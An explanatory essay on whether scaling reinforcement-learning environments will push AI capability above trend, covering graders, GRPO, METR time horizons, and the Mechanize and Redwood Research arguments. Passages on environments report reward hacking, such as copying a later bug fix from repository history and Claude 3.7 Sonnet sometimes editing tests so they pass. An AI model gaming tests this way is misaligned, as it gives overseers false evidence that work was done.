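# Will scaling up reinforcement-learning environments sharply accelerate AI progress?

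## How models learn from environments, and what would count as an acceleration

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use RL after a first stage called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about code, mathematics and office software, but it has been trained only to predict the next piece of text, so developers use RL to train it to complete tasks. This requires a setting in which the model can act, a task to attempt and a way to score the outcome. The industry calls these practice settings environments, and the leading AI companies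 have put growing effort into building them since late 2024.

People who follow the field disagree about how much scaling up reinforcement-learning environments will improve models, and how quickly. Their positions are easy to confuse, because people on every side can expect rapid progress and agree that environments contribute to it. Telling the positions apart requires understanding what a model learns from an environment and being careful about what "acceleration" means.

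### Environments, tasks and graders

An environment is the simulated setting in which a model acts during training, made up of the tools it may use and the files, programs or sites those tools affect. A task is one objective within an environment, together with the grader that scores attempts at it. The grader may be a test, a program or a second model, and the numerical score it gives is called the reward. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that succeed is the task's pass rate.

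Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give several examples of environments. One uses a code repository (the folder that holds a program's source files and their history), frozen at a moment when some of its tests fail. The model has to fix the bug, and the environment supplies an operating system and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. In a typical rollout, the model might list the files, run the tests, read the error message, change a few lines, run the tests again and end the attempt. The grader then runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not.

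Another example is an imitation of the spreadsheet program Excel. A task might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, which the grader compares with a reference solution. One imitation can support hundreds of different tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one, since preparing another repository takes relatively little work. Counts of "environments" are therefore a poor way to compare domains, because five hundred coding tasks may count as five hundred environments and five hundred spreadsheet tasks as one. The industry also uses the term loosely.

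*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a technical overview, divides an environment more finely and adds a part that outsiders tend to overlook, the scaffold. This is the software that shows the model what has happened so far, carries out the action it chooses and reports the result. The overview understandably treats the grader as the most important part. Tests and database comparisons are cheap to run and objective, so the tasks they can score are easy to verify. If the goal is a clear explanation or a well-designed program, developers usually fall back on a judging model with a list of criteria, which is easier to fool.

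Even tests can reward the wrong behavior. A repository's history may include a later version of the code with the bug already fixed, and a model can copy that fix. The tests then pass, and training rewards the copying. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important mark of an environment's quality. A milder problem is that a clumsy fix can pass the same tests as an elegant one, so training on tests alone doesn't particularly reward good engineering.

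### One training step

Several algorithms can use rewards to train a model. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO compares each rollout with others by the same model on the same task.

Suppose the model attempts the repository task eight times and the tests pass twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the group average is 0.25. Subtracting the average leaves +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43, which gives each successful rollout an "advantage" of +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. The training software changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the sequences of words and commands in the two successful rollouts somewhat more likely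 and those in the six failed ones somewhat less likely, in proportion to the advantages. Then it moves on to other tasks.

The grader gives the whole rollout one score, and every step receives the same advantage. If a successful rollout included a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour along with the fix. The hope is that over many rollouts the detours cancel out and the habits that successful rollouts share remain. One score carries little information about an attempt that may have run to hundreds of actions, which is one reason RL needs so many attempts.

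*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives an exact formula for how much a task teaches a model when rewards are 0 or 1. If *k* of *G* rollouts succeed, the update equals the contrast between the successful and the failed rollouts, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. With eight rollouts, the multiplier is 0.33 for one success, 0.43 for two and 0.5, its maximum, for four. It is zero for no successes or eight, because every reward then equals the average, leaving no rollouts to reinforce or discourage. A task with a pass rate of 0% or 100% therefore teaches the model nothing, however much computation goes into attempting it.

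Models learn only occasionally from tasks near those extremes. If the true pass rate is *p*, the chance that all *G* rollouts get the same result, and so provide no learning signal, is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, this happens about 10% of the time at a pass rate of 25%, but 85% of the time at 2%. A developer who wants to train on such a hard task therefore needs many more attempts. With 128 rollouts, the chance of getting no signal at a 2% pass rate drops to about 8%. This fits what Barber and Denain heard from practitioners, several of whom wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

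The waste can be large. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. In groups of eight, 44% of the problems would have given no signal. In groups of 64, 17% still would have given none. The model had solved 11% of the problems either every time or never. These figures describe one small model on one collection, and the formula leaves out some of the limits that real training places on each update, so they should not be taken as the waste rate at a leading lab. Developers have remedies, such as discarding groups that give no signal and sampling replacements, but the discarded rollouts still use computation.

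At any lab, a task's difficulty depends on the model being trained. A task is useful while the model solves it sometimes. One person told Barber and Denain that a task might be ready to discard at a pass rate of around 70%, while tasks now at 0% come within reach as training proceeds. As its models improve, a company therefore needs a supply of harder tasks just to keep them learning at the same rate. A large and growing effort on environments could speed up progress, or it could only maintain the current pace.

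### From mathematics to office work

Developers had earlier used RL on language models to make chatbots more agreeable to human raters, mostly without giving the models tools. The current use began with OpenAI's o1, which was released in preview in September 2024 and trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. A preliminary version, R1-Zero, was trained with RL directly from the base model, without first learning from worked examples. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since revised) describes R1-Zero's rewards as coming from rules, such as matching the final answer or executing the code, plus a format check. Labs then made coding tasks more like real programming work, moving from isolated bug fixes towards environments with issue trackers and code editors. Imitation websites let models practise "computer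 use", meaning clicking and typing. Office tasks came next, such as filing an expense report or updating a customer database, and Barber and Denain's interviewees expected them to be a main area of growth.

### The time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

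Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and some took eight hours or more, such as rewriting a financial program to run about thirty times faster. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, and models attempted the same tasks about eight times each. For each model the researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve,

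p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon came out four to six times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon can thus be relied on, in this weaker sense, only for tasks of 20 to 30 minutes.

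A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

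The measure mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its times come from people who were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. A task that takes a newcomer two hours may therefore take well under half an hour for someone who knows the project. The tasks are also tidy, and a program can check whether each one succeeded. METR found that performance fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

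In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that adds longer and more open-ended work. Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This selection matters more than usual here because labs can also build environments most easily from tidy, automatically scored software tasks. If better coding environments were about to raise capability sharply, the gain would probably appear first in the time horizon, which might well overstate the improvement in ordinary work. The time horizon might not reflect a large improvement in spreadsheet skills.

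Time-horizon estimates are also imprecise for the most capable models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because too few tasks were hard enough for the model to fail. METR itself calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that task suite. The scale may also be uneven for shorter tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. If so, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A run of quick doublings may therefore show only that models were moving through a range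 where longer tasks are barely harder.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by contrast, is broad but has no concrete unit. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one number for each model. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point does not correspond to any amount of work, so the ECI can show that models improved more in one year than in another, but it cannot show what the improvement is good for. Because the ECI averages over many subjects, a sharp gain in one of them may barely change a model's score, and it does not measure abilities that none of its benchmarks test.

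Steady progress multiplies the time horizon by the same factor each year, which gives a straight line only on a logarithmic scale, and adds the same number of points to the ECI each year. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the ECI scores of models that held the top score when they came out, with a band that should contain the next such model nine times in ten. In June 2026 the upper edge of that band was about 5 points above the line. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a single model would have had to arrive more than four months ahead of the trend to score above the band.

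### Fast is not the same as faster

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240). At a rounded 210 days, the horizon doubles 1.74 times a year, which multiplies it by about 3.3. A model line that starts the year with a two-hour horizon ends it at nearly seven hours and ends the following year at about 22 hours. If the doubling time halves to 105 days, the horizon doubles twice as many times a year, which squares the yearly factor to about 11.

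Progress at the first of these rates is already very fast. The time horizon would grow from two hours to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in about three years and eight months. That growth would not be an acceleration, because the doubling time stays constant even though the horizon gains more hours every year. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay from an AI safety organisation, makes this point against people who take any impressive advance as a break in the trend. Here, above-trend progress means progress faster than an extrapolation of the recent rate. On the time horizon, that is a shorter doubling time or a model well above the trend line. On the ECI, it is more points a year than before.

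Progress can depart from the trend in two ways. It may jump once and then resume its old rate, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. Or the slope may increase, so the lead over the old trend keeps growing. The table shows three hypothetical cases for a model line that starts with a two-hour horizon.

| Case | At the change | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
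| Doubling every 210 days, no change | 2 hours | 6.7 hours | 22 hours |
| One-off fourfold jump, then doubling every 210 days | 8 hours | 27 hours | 89 hours |
| No jump, doubling every 105 days from then on | 2 hours | 22 hours | 248 hours |

The fourfold jump puts the models a constant 420 days ahead of the old schedule, while the steeper slope gains them an extra year's worth of progress every year. These are very different futures for anyone planning around AI, but a year after the change the horizon is 27 hours with the jump and 22 hours with the steeper slope, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The path in between would help distinguish the two, since a jump comes all at once, but a handful of model releases with wide error bars may not reveal that path, so a one-off gain can look like a steeper trend for quite some time.

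### The question and three answers

The question is whether more and better RL environments will by themselves raise AI capability above its recent trend, and if so, whether the result will be a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

TheQualifier "by itself" is needed because capability may rise above trend for other reasons. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR examined internal data at Anthropic in autumn 2026, it found progress on well-specified tasks running at about double its earlier pace and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up, with much uncertainty, to the company's use of AI in its own research. Some of that AI use may have gone into building environments, so the causes can't be cleanly separated, but an acceleration alone would not show that environments were responsible. "Recent" is needed because the result can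 depend on where the trend line starts. A line fitted since 2019 runs mostly through models that predate the current use of RL, while one fitted since late 2024 already includes whatever the environments of that period contributed, so the same new model could lie well above the first line and on the second. The later line is the fairer test because the claim is that the next round of environments will do more than the last.

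One answer is that capability will jump above its existing trend once companies properly scale up their environments for the first time. On this view, they have so far spent their reinforcement-learning compute on too few environments, and those were too low in quality.

Redwood Research rejects that argument and expects the trend to continue. Companies have been improving their environments all along, so those improvements helped produce the trend, and just sustaining it would take further improvements.

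The remaining answer is that returns will shrink. Each further increase in RL compute and environments would improve models less than the one before, and as the easy gains run out, progress would fall back below the recent trend unless something else sustained it.

People who hold any of these positions can still think environments are important. Redwood Research expects the quality of environments to drive a substantial part of progress but thinks a jump is unlikely. Someone who expects diminishing returns can also think progress would slow even more sharply if companies stopped building new environments. An input can be necessary to sustain a trend without raising progress above it, just as a factory may need more coal every year to keep growing at the same rate.

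## The case that better environments will bring a jump in capability

The fullest published argument for a jump comes from the founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that builds RL environments and sells them to the leading AI labs. The founders therefore have a commercial reason to think the labs need better environments. But they explained their reasoning in unusual detail in a series of essays from May to August 2025, and readers can check much of it for themselves.

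### The comparison with GPT-3

Before 2020, a developer who wanted a program to translate or answer questions usually pretrained a language model on general text, then trained it further on examples of that one task. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made much of this second step unnecessary. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, and it often did better than models trained specifically for that task.

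Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that reinforcement learning was still at the stage language models were at before GPT-3. Labs trained models in a small number of specialized environments, and the models' skills broke down quickly in unfamiliar settings. The three expected labs to move to thousands of varied environments and the resulting models to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

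Training in more varied environments should teach a model more general habits. A model that practises in only one kind of code repository can earn rewards with tricks that work nowhere else. Across thousands of dissimilar environments, those tricks rarely help, but checking one's work or recovering from a mistake helps almost everywhere, so training should mostly reinforce habits like these. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) attribute poor generalization to the data rather than the algorithms. They give the hypothetical example of training GPT-4 on all the text that existed in 1980, which would be far too little to learn from even with enough computation.

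They thought environments in early 2025 were just as meagre. Many gave the model no internet access, and most couldn't accommodate several agents working together. A standard connection to the messaging program Slack didn't support search or notifications. They hoped richer environments would eventually produce models that learn on the job from their own successes and failures, which would be a much bigger change than higher scores on coding tests.

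Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) point out in *Sweatshop data is over* that AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself, used more training computation than GPT-3 but could only play Go. They attribute this difference in generality mainly to what the two systems trained on. The systems differed in other ways too, but the example shows that a lot of RL in one narrow setting need not produce any general ability.

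A newer study gives some support to the emphasis on data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes the study, done with a Princeton student, which compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Patel is an investor in Mechanize, though the study concerned pretraining, not RL. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, accumulated over seven years, which sounds more like the source of a steady trend than of a jump.

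### Ten thousand years of practice

Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice the change would take. They start from DeepSeek-R1, which they say trained on about 600,000 math problems. At five minutes of human work per problem, that is a little under six years of work around the clock, or 25 years at 2,000 hours a year. For comparison, GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which they estimate would take people tens of thousands of years to write.

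The RL stage of R1 used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or floating-point operations, the elementary calculations in which the industry measures training. The authors take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP as comparable to what leading labs were then spending on pretraining. If a minute of task time continues to absorb the same amount of computation, then

task time = 6 years × (6 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6 × 10²³) = 6,000 years.

They conclude that about 10,000 years is probably the right order of magnitude. They compare this with the effort behind very large software projects such as Windows Server 2008 and the game *GTA V*, although the comparison is loose if the estimates for those projects count ordinary working years.

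The result depends heavily on how labs train. A future lab that used four times as many rollouts per task as R1's developers did would need only 1,500 years of task time to use up the same computation. Going through the collection four times as often, or training a model that needs four times as much computation per token, would have the same effect. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how rollouts and repetitions will change. The number of tasks is even less certain, because it depends on their length. Six thousand years could mean 600 million five-minute problems, about 6 million tasks that each take a person a working day, or 300,000 that each take a working month.

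The economic part of the argument is the most persuasive. RL was so small a part of training computation that a lab could increase it a thousandfold, to the level of pretraining, and only about double the total. A lab can do this only once, because when RL already takes half the computation, another tenfold increase in it raises the total more than fivefold. So even if the argument is right, it supports a one-time jump better than a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

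### Replication training

Nobody can write 10,000 years' worth of tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues propose deriving them from existing software, a method they call replication training. A developer picks a program, such as a small command-line tool that encrypts files, and prepares a detailed specification of what it does. The model receives the specification and has to write its own program that behaves identically to the original. The grader tests whether the two programs match, and the model earns the reward if they do.

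The approach is attractive because the internet is full of software, just as it was full of text, and every finished program already contains the right answer. Under the proposal, training would begin with simple tools that implement obscure encryption and hashing algorithms, then move on to websites, professional software and games. Obscure programs are a sensible place to start, since a model may have seen the source code of famous ones during pretraining and could reproduce it from memory.

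They expect the exercise to teach habits that models of the time lacked. To copy a 10,000-line encryption tool, a model has to read long instructions closely and follow them exactly. It has to notice its earlier mistakes and keep working on a task that might take a person a month. It also can't stop at a copy that only looks good enough, because the grader will detect the difference.

Under such strict grading, a model that never produces an exact match learns nothing from the task. Developers would therefore have to start with small programs or single features and increase the difficulty as the model improves, or give partial credit, which makes the grading less clear-cut.

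Barnett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Writing tests that cover everything a program does takes substantial engineering effort. The tasks are also artificial, because programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software, except when moving it to a new system or rewriting an old one. They also doubt that replication training would lead to the full automation of labor. They think it could produce models that complete very complex software projects from precise specifications but still manage and plan poorly outside software. They describe it as a bridge to whatever method comes next.

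### What pretraining had

GPT-3's training text was enormous, varied and nearly free, because people had written it for their own reasons. It also needed no separate grader, since the training software can check each prediction against the next word in the text. Morris (2025), writing in *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs* after several months of RL research at Meta, notes that developers could scrape the entire web for pretraining, whereas current RL works only where a program can score the answer. OpenThoughts, a public collection for training reasoning models, had four categories: code, mathematics, science and puzzles. Morris adds that no one really knows which skills are worth teaching through RL or how to combine them, so labs would have to train many models on different mixtures and compare the results.

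Morris would rather apply RL to ordinary web text. The model would reason before predicting the next words of a page and earn a reward for predicting them well. If this worked, RL could have its GPT-3 moment without thousands of new environments. At the time, Morris knew of only one published attempt, which used a small set of mathematics questions, and thought it too narrow to settle whether the idea works.

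Defining success is also hard. Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's essay on AI research, objected that environments have to turn vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. That is a fair answer for AI research, but it doesn't provide a way to grade legal advice or product design.

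Tasks made carefully by hand are also in far shorter supply than a free corpus of text. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that benchmarks for agents typically contain a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. Mechanize's production is slow relative to its founders' estimate. The company tells job applicants that it has around 35 people and that one engineer usually takes about a week to produce a task, with most of the effort spent making the grader fair and reliable. If all 35 built tasks for 50 weeks a year, they would finish 1,750 a year. At that rate, the 300,000 month-long tasks in the calculation above would take about 170 years. This is not a forecast of the industry's output, because many other companies make environments and AI tools already help.

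Two months after the GPT-3 essay, the founders put less emphasis on abundance. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) predicts that labs will favor quality over quantity and turn away from tasks that software generates in bulk. This can be consistent with replication training, because real programs vary more than tasks generated from a template and engineers can still write careful tests for each program. But each task then costs more, and the tasks are less like the free text used to train GPT-3.

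Comparing the two kinds of training by human time also makes RL look better than it should. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* emphasizes that pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, while RL may give it a single score after thousands or millions of tokens. If a lab had a model attempt 300,000 month-long tasks 64 times each, it would collect about 19 million scores, whereas GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens. Ten thousand years of tasks therefore isn't equivalent to the same amount of writing, though a score on a month of work may well teach a model something that no amount of text could.

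The analogy depends most on whether training on enough varied tasks eventually lets models do new ones without further training. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) expected labs to run RL across hundreds of specialized domains. Their forecast resembles Mechanize's, but their reasoning differs. They stress that models optimize precisely for their training data, which suggests that labs need hundreds of domains because each one has to be covered. Capability would then improve one domain at a time, without a sudden jump across the rest. However, they also give an example that supports generalization, which is that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to do so.

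By September 2026, some researchers thought RL was already generalizing. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, said so in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He thought it possible but unlikely that models would excel at everything people put into an environment and still disappoint in the real world. His view supports the idea that varied practice produces general skill. But it also complicates the prediction that a GPT-3 moment is still to come, since part of the expected gain would already have arrived without an obvious single leap.

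Even a GPT-3 moment might not push progress above the existing trend. METR's estimate that the time horizon doubles every seven months covers the period since 2019, which includes the release of GPT-3, although measurements of such early models are noisy. Barnett and colleagues predict a change in what models can do "soon" but give no date or size, so their prediction is compatible with either a sharp break from the trend or its continuation.

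### "The real scale-up has not happened"

Redwood Research describes a second version of the case, which doesn't depend on an analogy with GPT-3. In this version, companies had trouble finding enough decent environments quickly, so they scaled up RL with very poor ones. Good environments could arrive fairly soon, and performance would then rise a lot. The modest returns to RL so far would therefore be weak evidence of what RL can do, because companies increased the computation without giving models much worth learning.

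The essay on cheap tasks contains the best argument that the gain might be sudden. Erdil and colleagues treat computation and tasks as complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. In their example, one round of training on a task uses 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each, priced at the $15 per million that xAI then charged customers for Grok 4 output. A round then costs $480, and five rounds over the task's lifetime cost $2,400. A lab that saves money by buying a $100 task may waste most of the $2,400. If labs had been doing this on a large scale, they had already bought much of the computing power needed for the next improvement, and better tasks would let them make it without waiting for new data centers.

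There is good evidence that environments in early 2025 had serious flaws. Dylan Patel and AJ recount that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited tests to make them pass instead of fixing the code. Anthropic greatly reduced this behavior in Claude 4, partly by improving its environments. However, Claude 4 came out only about three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a company repairs its environments between releases, the gains come gradually and are part of the existing trend in AI progress.

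So the second version requires that environments have been much worse than the labs could reasonably have made them, and that they improve suddenly. A shortage of skilled people might explain why the environments were so poor, since even a lab with plenty of money can't immediately find enough engineers who know how models cheat. But the same shortage makes a sudden improvement less likely, because these engineers will probably still be scarce next year. A sudden improvement is easier to imagine if models learn to build good environments themselves.

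### Untapped gains in early 2025

Ryan Greenblatt, who also wrote Redwood Research's essay, found the third version of the argument fairly compelling around December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3. As Greenblatt (2025) recalls in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?*, RL compute was still low, so companies could increase it quickly. OpenAI also seemed to have concentrated on single-turn problems, in which the model reads a question and gives one answer, and not to have tried hard to train models on long software tasks. If so, the first company to do this properly might see rapid gains. Training on exercises such as competition programming might also carry over to more useful work.

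This was a reasonable bet when Greenblatt made it. R1's published success rested largely on problems with a single checkable answer, and most public environments in mid-2025 were still single-turn. But public environments were a poor guide to private ones. According to Dylan Patel and AJ, OpenAI trained o3 on environments with multiple tool uses. Greenblatt also came to think that OpenAI had focused o3 on software more than it had first appeared, and that the returns weren't especially large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had performed somewhat worse than the argument led him to expect.

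Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that a time horizon above six hours would count as a large jump, well above trend. The time horizon of o3 was about an hour and a half, so at the faster pace of 2024 and 2025, with a doubling every four months, the next model would be at about three hours. Greenblatt's central guess was slightly lower, at two hours and 45 minutes. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. This is fairly clear evidence against the idea that OpenAI could get a large jump just by focusing on long software tasks. It is weaker evidence against the second version, because a believer can always reply that GPT-5's environments were poor as well.

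One commenter, who mostly agreed with Greenblatt, thought the argument still had some merit and compared it with the history of chatbots. In 2020 one could foresee that companies would turn language models into popular chatbots. By mid-2022 this hadn't happened, and some well-informed people wondered whether the technology had stalled. ChatGPT appeared that November. Developers had needed time to work out the problems, and a couple of disappointing years were only weak evidence against the idea.

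The comparison is a good reason not to give up on an approach after two or three releases. But the sudden rise in late 2022 was in the number of users. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model months earlier, and a chat window made it much easier to use. A product can take off once it becomes convenient enough, even if capability is improving smoothly, so the episode doesn't show that capability tends to arrive late and then jump. The reply is also hard to test without a deadline, because people can repeat it after every disappointing model.

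### A jump without short timelines

Mechanize's founders profited from the demand for environments. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* reported talks on a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, in which Google would hire some of the staff and license the technology. In September, the Chinese outlet IT之家 relayed a report that Google had completed the deal (*谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购*). The price suggests that Google badly wanted people who could make and judge difficult coding tasks, but not necessarily that it expected a jump in capability, because a company that is behind in coding would also pay a lot to catch up.

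The founders had an interest in selling environments, but not all of them predicted rapid automation. Epoch AI recorded a discussion in which Erdil's and Barnett's timelines for important milestones differed by a factor of two or three. In spring 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil put the full automation of remote work about 30 years away, with Besiroglu somewhat more optimistic. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has since shortened that estimate considerably. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published in November, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even with that date, Erdil expects AI systems to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store within the next year.

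These views are consistent because environments help most where a grader can recognize good work. Erdil and colleagues argued in May 2025 that checking whether an agent's code passes tests is much easier than grading whether it has understood a customer who doesn't quite know what they want. They suggested that software engineering might be one of the first white-collar jobs AI begins to automate and one of the last it finishes automating. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, similarly told Patel in September 2026 that a new model amazes people, but after a month or so of use they run into places where its judgment is weak. Even if the model writes far more code than a person could, Schulman said, those weaknesses keep it from making a researcher a hundred times as productive.

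## The case that environment gains are already part of the trend

By September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt no longer believed that companies could get a large jump just by applying RL to long software tasks. Some readers replied that the companies had trained on poor environments, so the real scale-up was still to come. In the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt answered that improvements to environments were "priced in", meaning that the recent trend in AI progress already reflects a steady stream of better environments.

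### How large advances add up to a steady trend

Researchers keep finding improvements, and to people inside an AI company many of these look big enough to speed up overall progress. Greenblatt thinks they mostly just add up to the usual trend, and that progress would have slowed without them. Staying on trend therefore requires a continuing supply of promising ideas, and having none in sight would be a reason to expect a slowdown.

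One of Greenblatt's examples is a rumoured advance at OpenAI in checking answers that are hard to grade, which supposedly led to the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in software engineering. Google DeepMind did about as well at the Olympiad, probably without this advance. Greenblatt adds that three months of progress already feels huge to the people who make it.

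Users can get the same impression. Some programmers who replied to Redwood Research found GPT-5 far above trend in their own work, while others found it worse than Claude. One of them pointed out that for any given codebase, some model is the first to be reliable enough to use. At that programmer's workplace it was an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later improvements were less noticeable because the model could already write the routine code. Steady improvement can therefore feel like a leap, at a different time for each user.

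Greenblatt's next premise is that better environments drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) gives the reasons. OpenAI had reported using ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and the base model had probably improved only a little, so most of the gain seemed to come from RL. Greenblatt understood that a shortage of useful environments was limiting RL, and thought OpenAI had probably needed many new ones to get from o1 to o3.

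In the same month, OpenAI (2025) said it had trained codex-1, the version of o3 behind its coding agent, with RL on real-world coding tasks in a variety of environments. This is good evidence that at least one leading lab was using realistic coding environments by spring 2025. It doesn't show how much progress those environments caused, because OpenAI was also spending more compute on RL and letting its models reason for longer.

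The last premise is that a lab that puts more people and money into environments has to take them from other work. Suppose a team would advance the lab's models by five weeks a year if it worked on pretraining data and by six if it built environments. Moving the team to environments gains the lab only one week a year, although the team can truthfully report six. Labs make such shifts all the time, so the trend already includes the resulting gains. If these premises are right, better environments will keep progress on trend but not raise it above the trend.

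### Many advances or a few

The history of pretraining gives mixed support to the idea that trends come from many advances. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 103 models that use the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 127 that don't. It estimated that the transformer was worth a sevenfold increase in compute. Over nine years, all improvements in methods together were worth about 20,000-fold, so the transformer's share on a logarithmic scale was

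log 7 ÷ log 20,000 ≈ 20%,

or nearly two years of progress. If even the field's most famous advance contributed only a fifth of the total, Greenblatt's picture looks about right.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a very different result by training small models with and without particular innovations. Most innovations made little difference. The transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text together accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale. The transformer's advantage over the older design also grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. With compute growing about fourfold a year, a single big advance could therefore produce years of steady gains.

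Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the 88% depends on a long extrapolation. But if they are right, the trend may be smooth mainly because compute has grown steadily, and one important advance could have a noticeable effect even among dozens of others. That effect might still appear gradually as compute grows, without an obvious jump.

Greenblatt's premises are also in some tension. Averaging keeps a trend smooth only if each source of progress is fairly small. If environments account for a third of yearly progress and their contribution suddenly doubles while everything else stays the same, total progress rises by a third, and a 210-day doubling time falls to about 158 days. So the more environments have contributed, the more a sudden improvement in them would matter. Greenblatt's argument holds only if their contribution stays near its recent size. That is plausible if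 labs have been improving environments steadily, but it doesn't follow from environments being important.

### How often AI trends break

Greenblatt accepts that trends sometimes break, and counts perhaps two massive breaks in about 20 years of AI. The first was deep learning at substantial scale, starting with AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. The second, which Greenblatt is less sure about, was scaling up pretraining on text, starting with OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. This suggests about one break per decade, though Greenblatt also finds one every 20 years or one every seven years plausible.

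If massive breaks in the trend come at random at a constant average rate of one per decade, the chance of at least one in a given two-year period is about 18%. The chance is about 10% if they average one every 20 years and 25% if they average one every seven. These figures include breaks from any cause, and better environments are only one possible cause.

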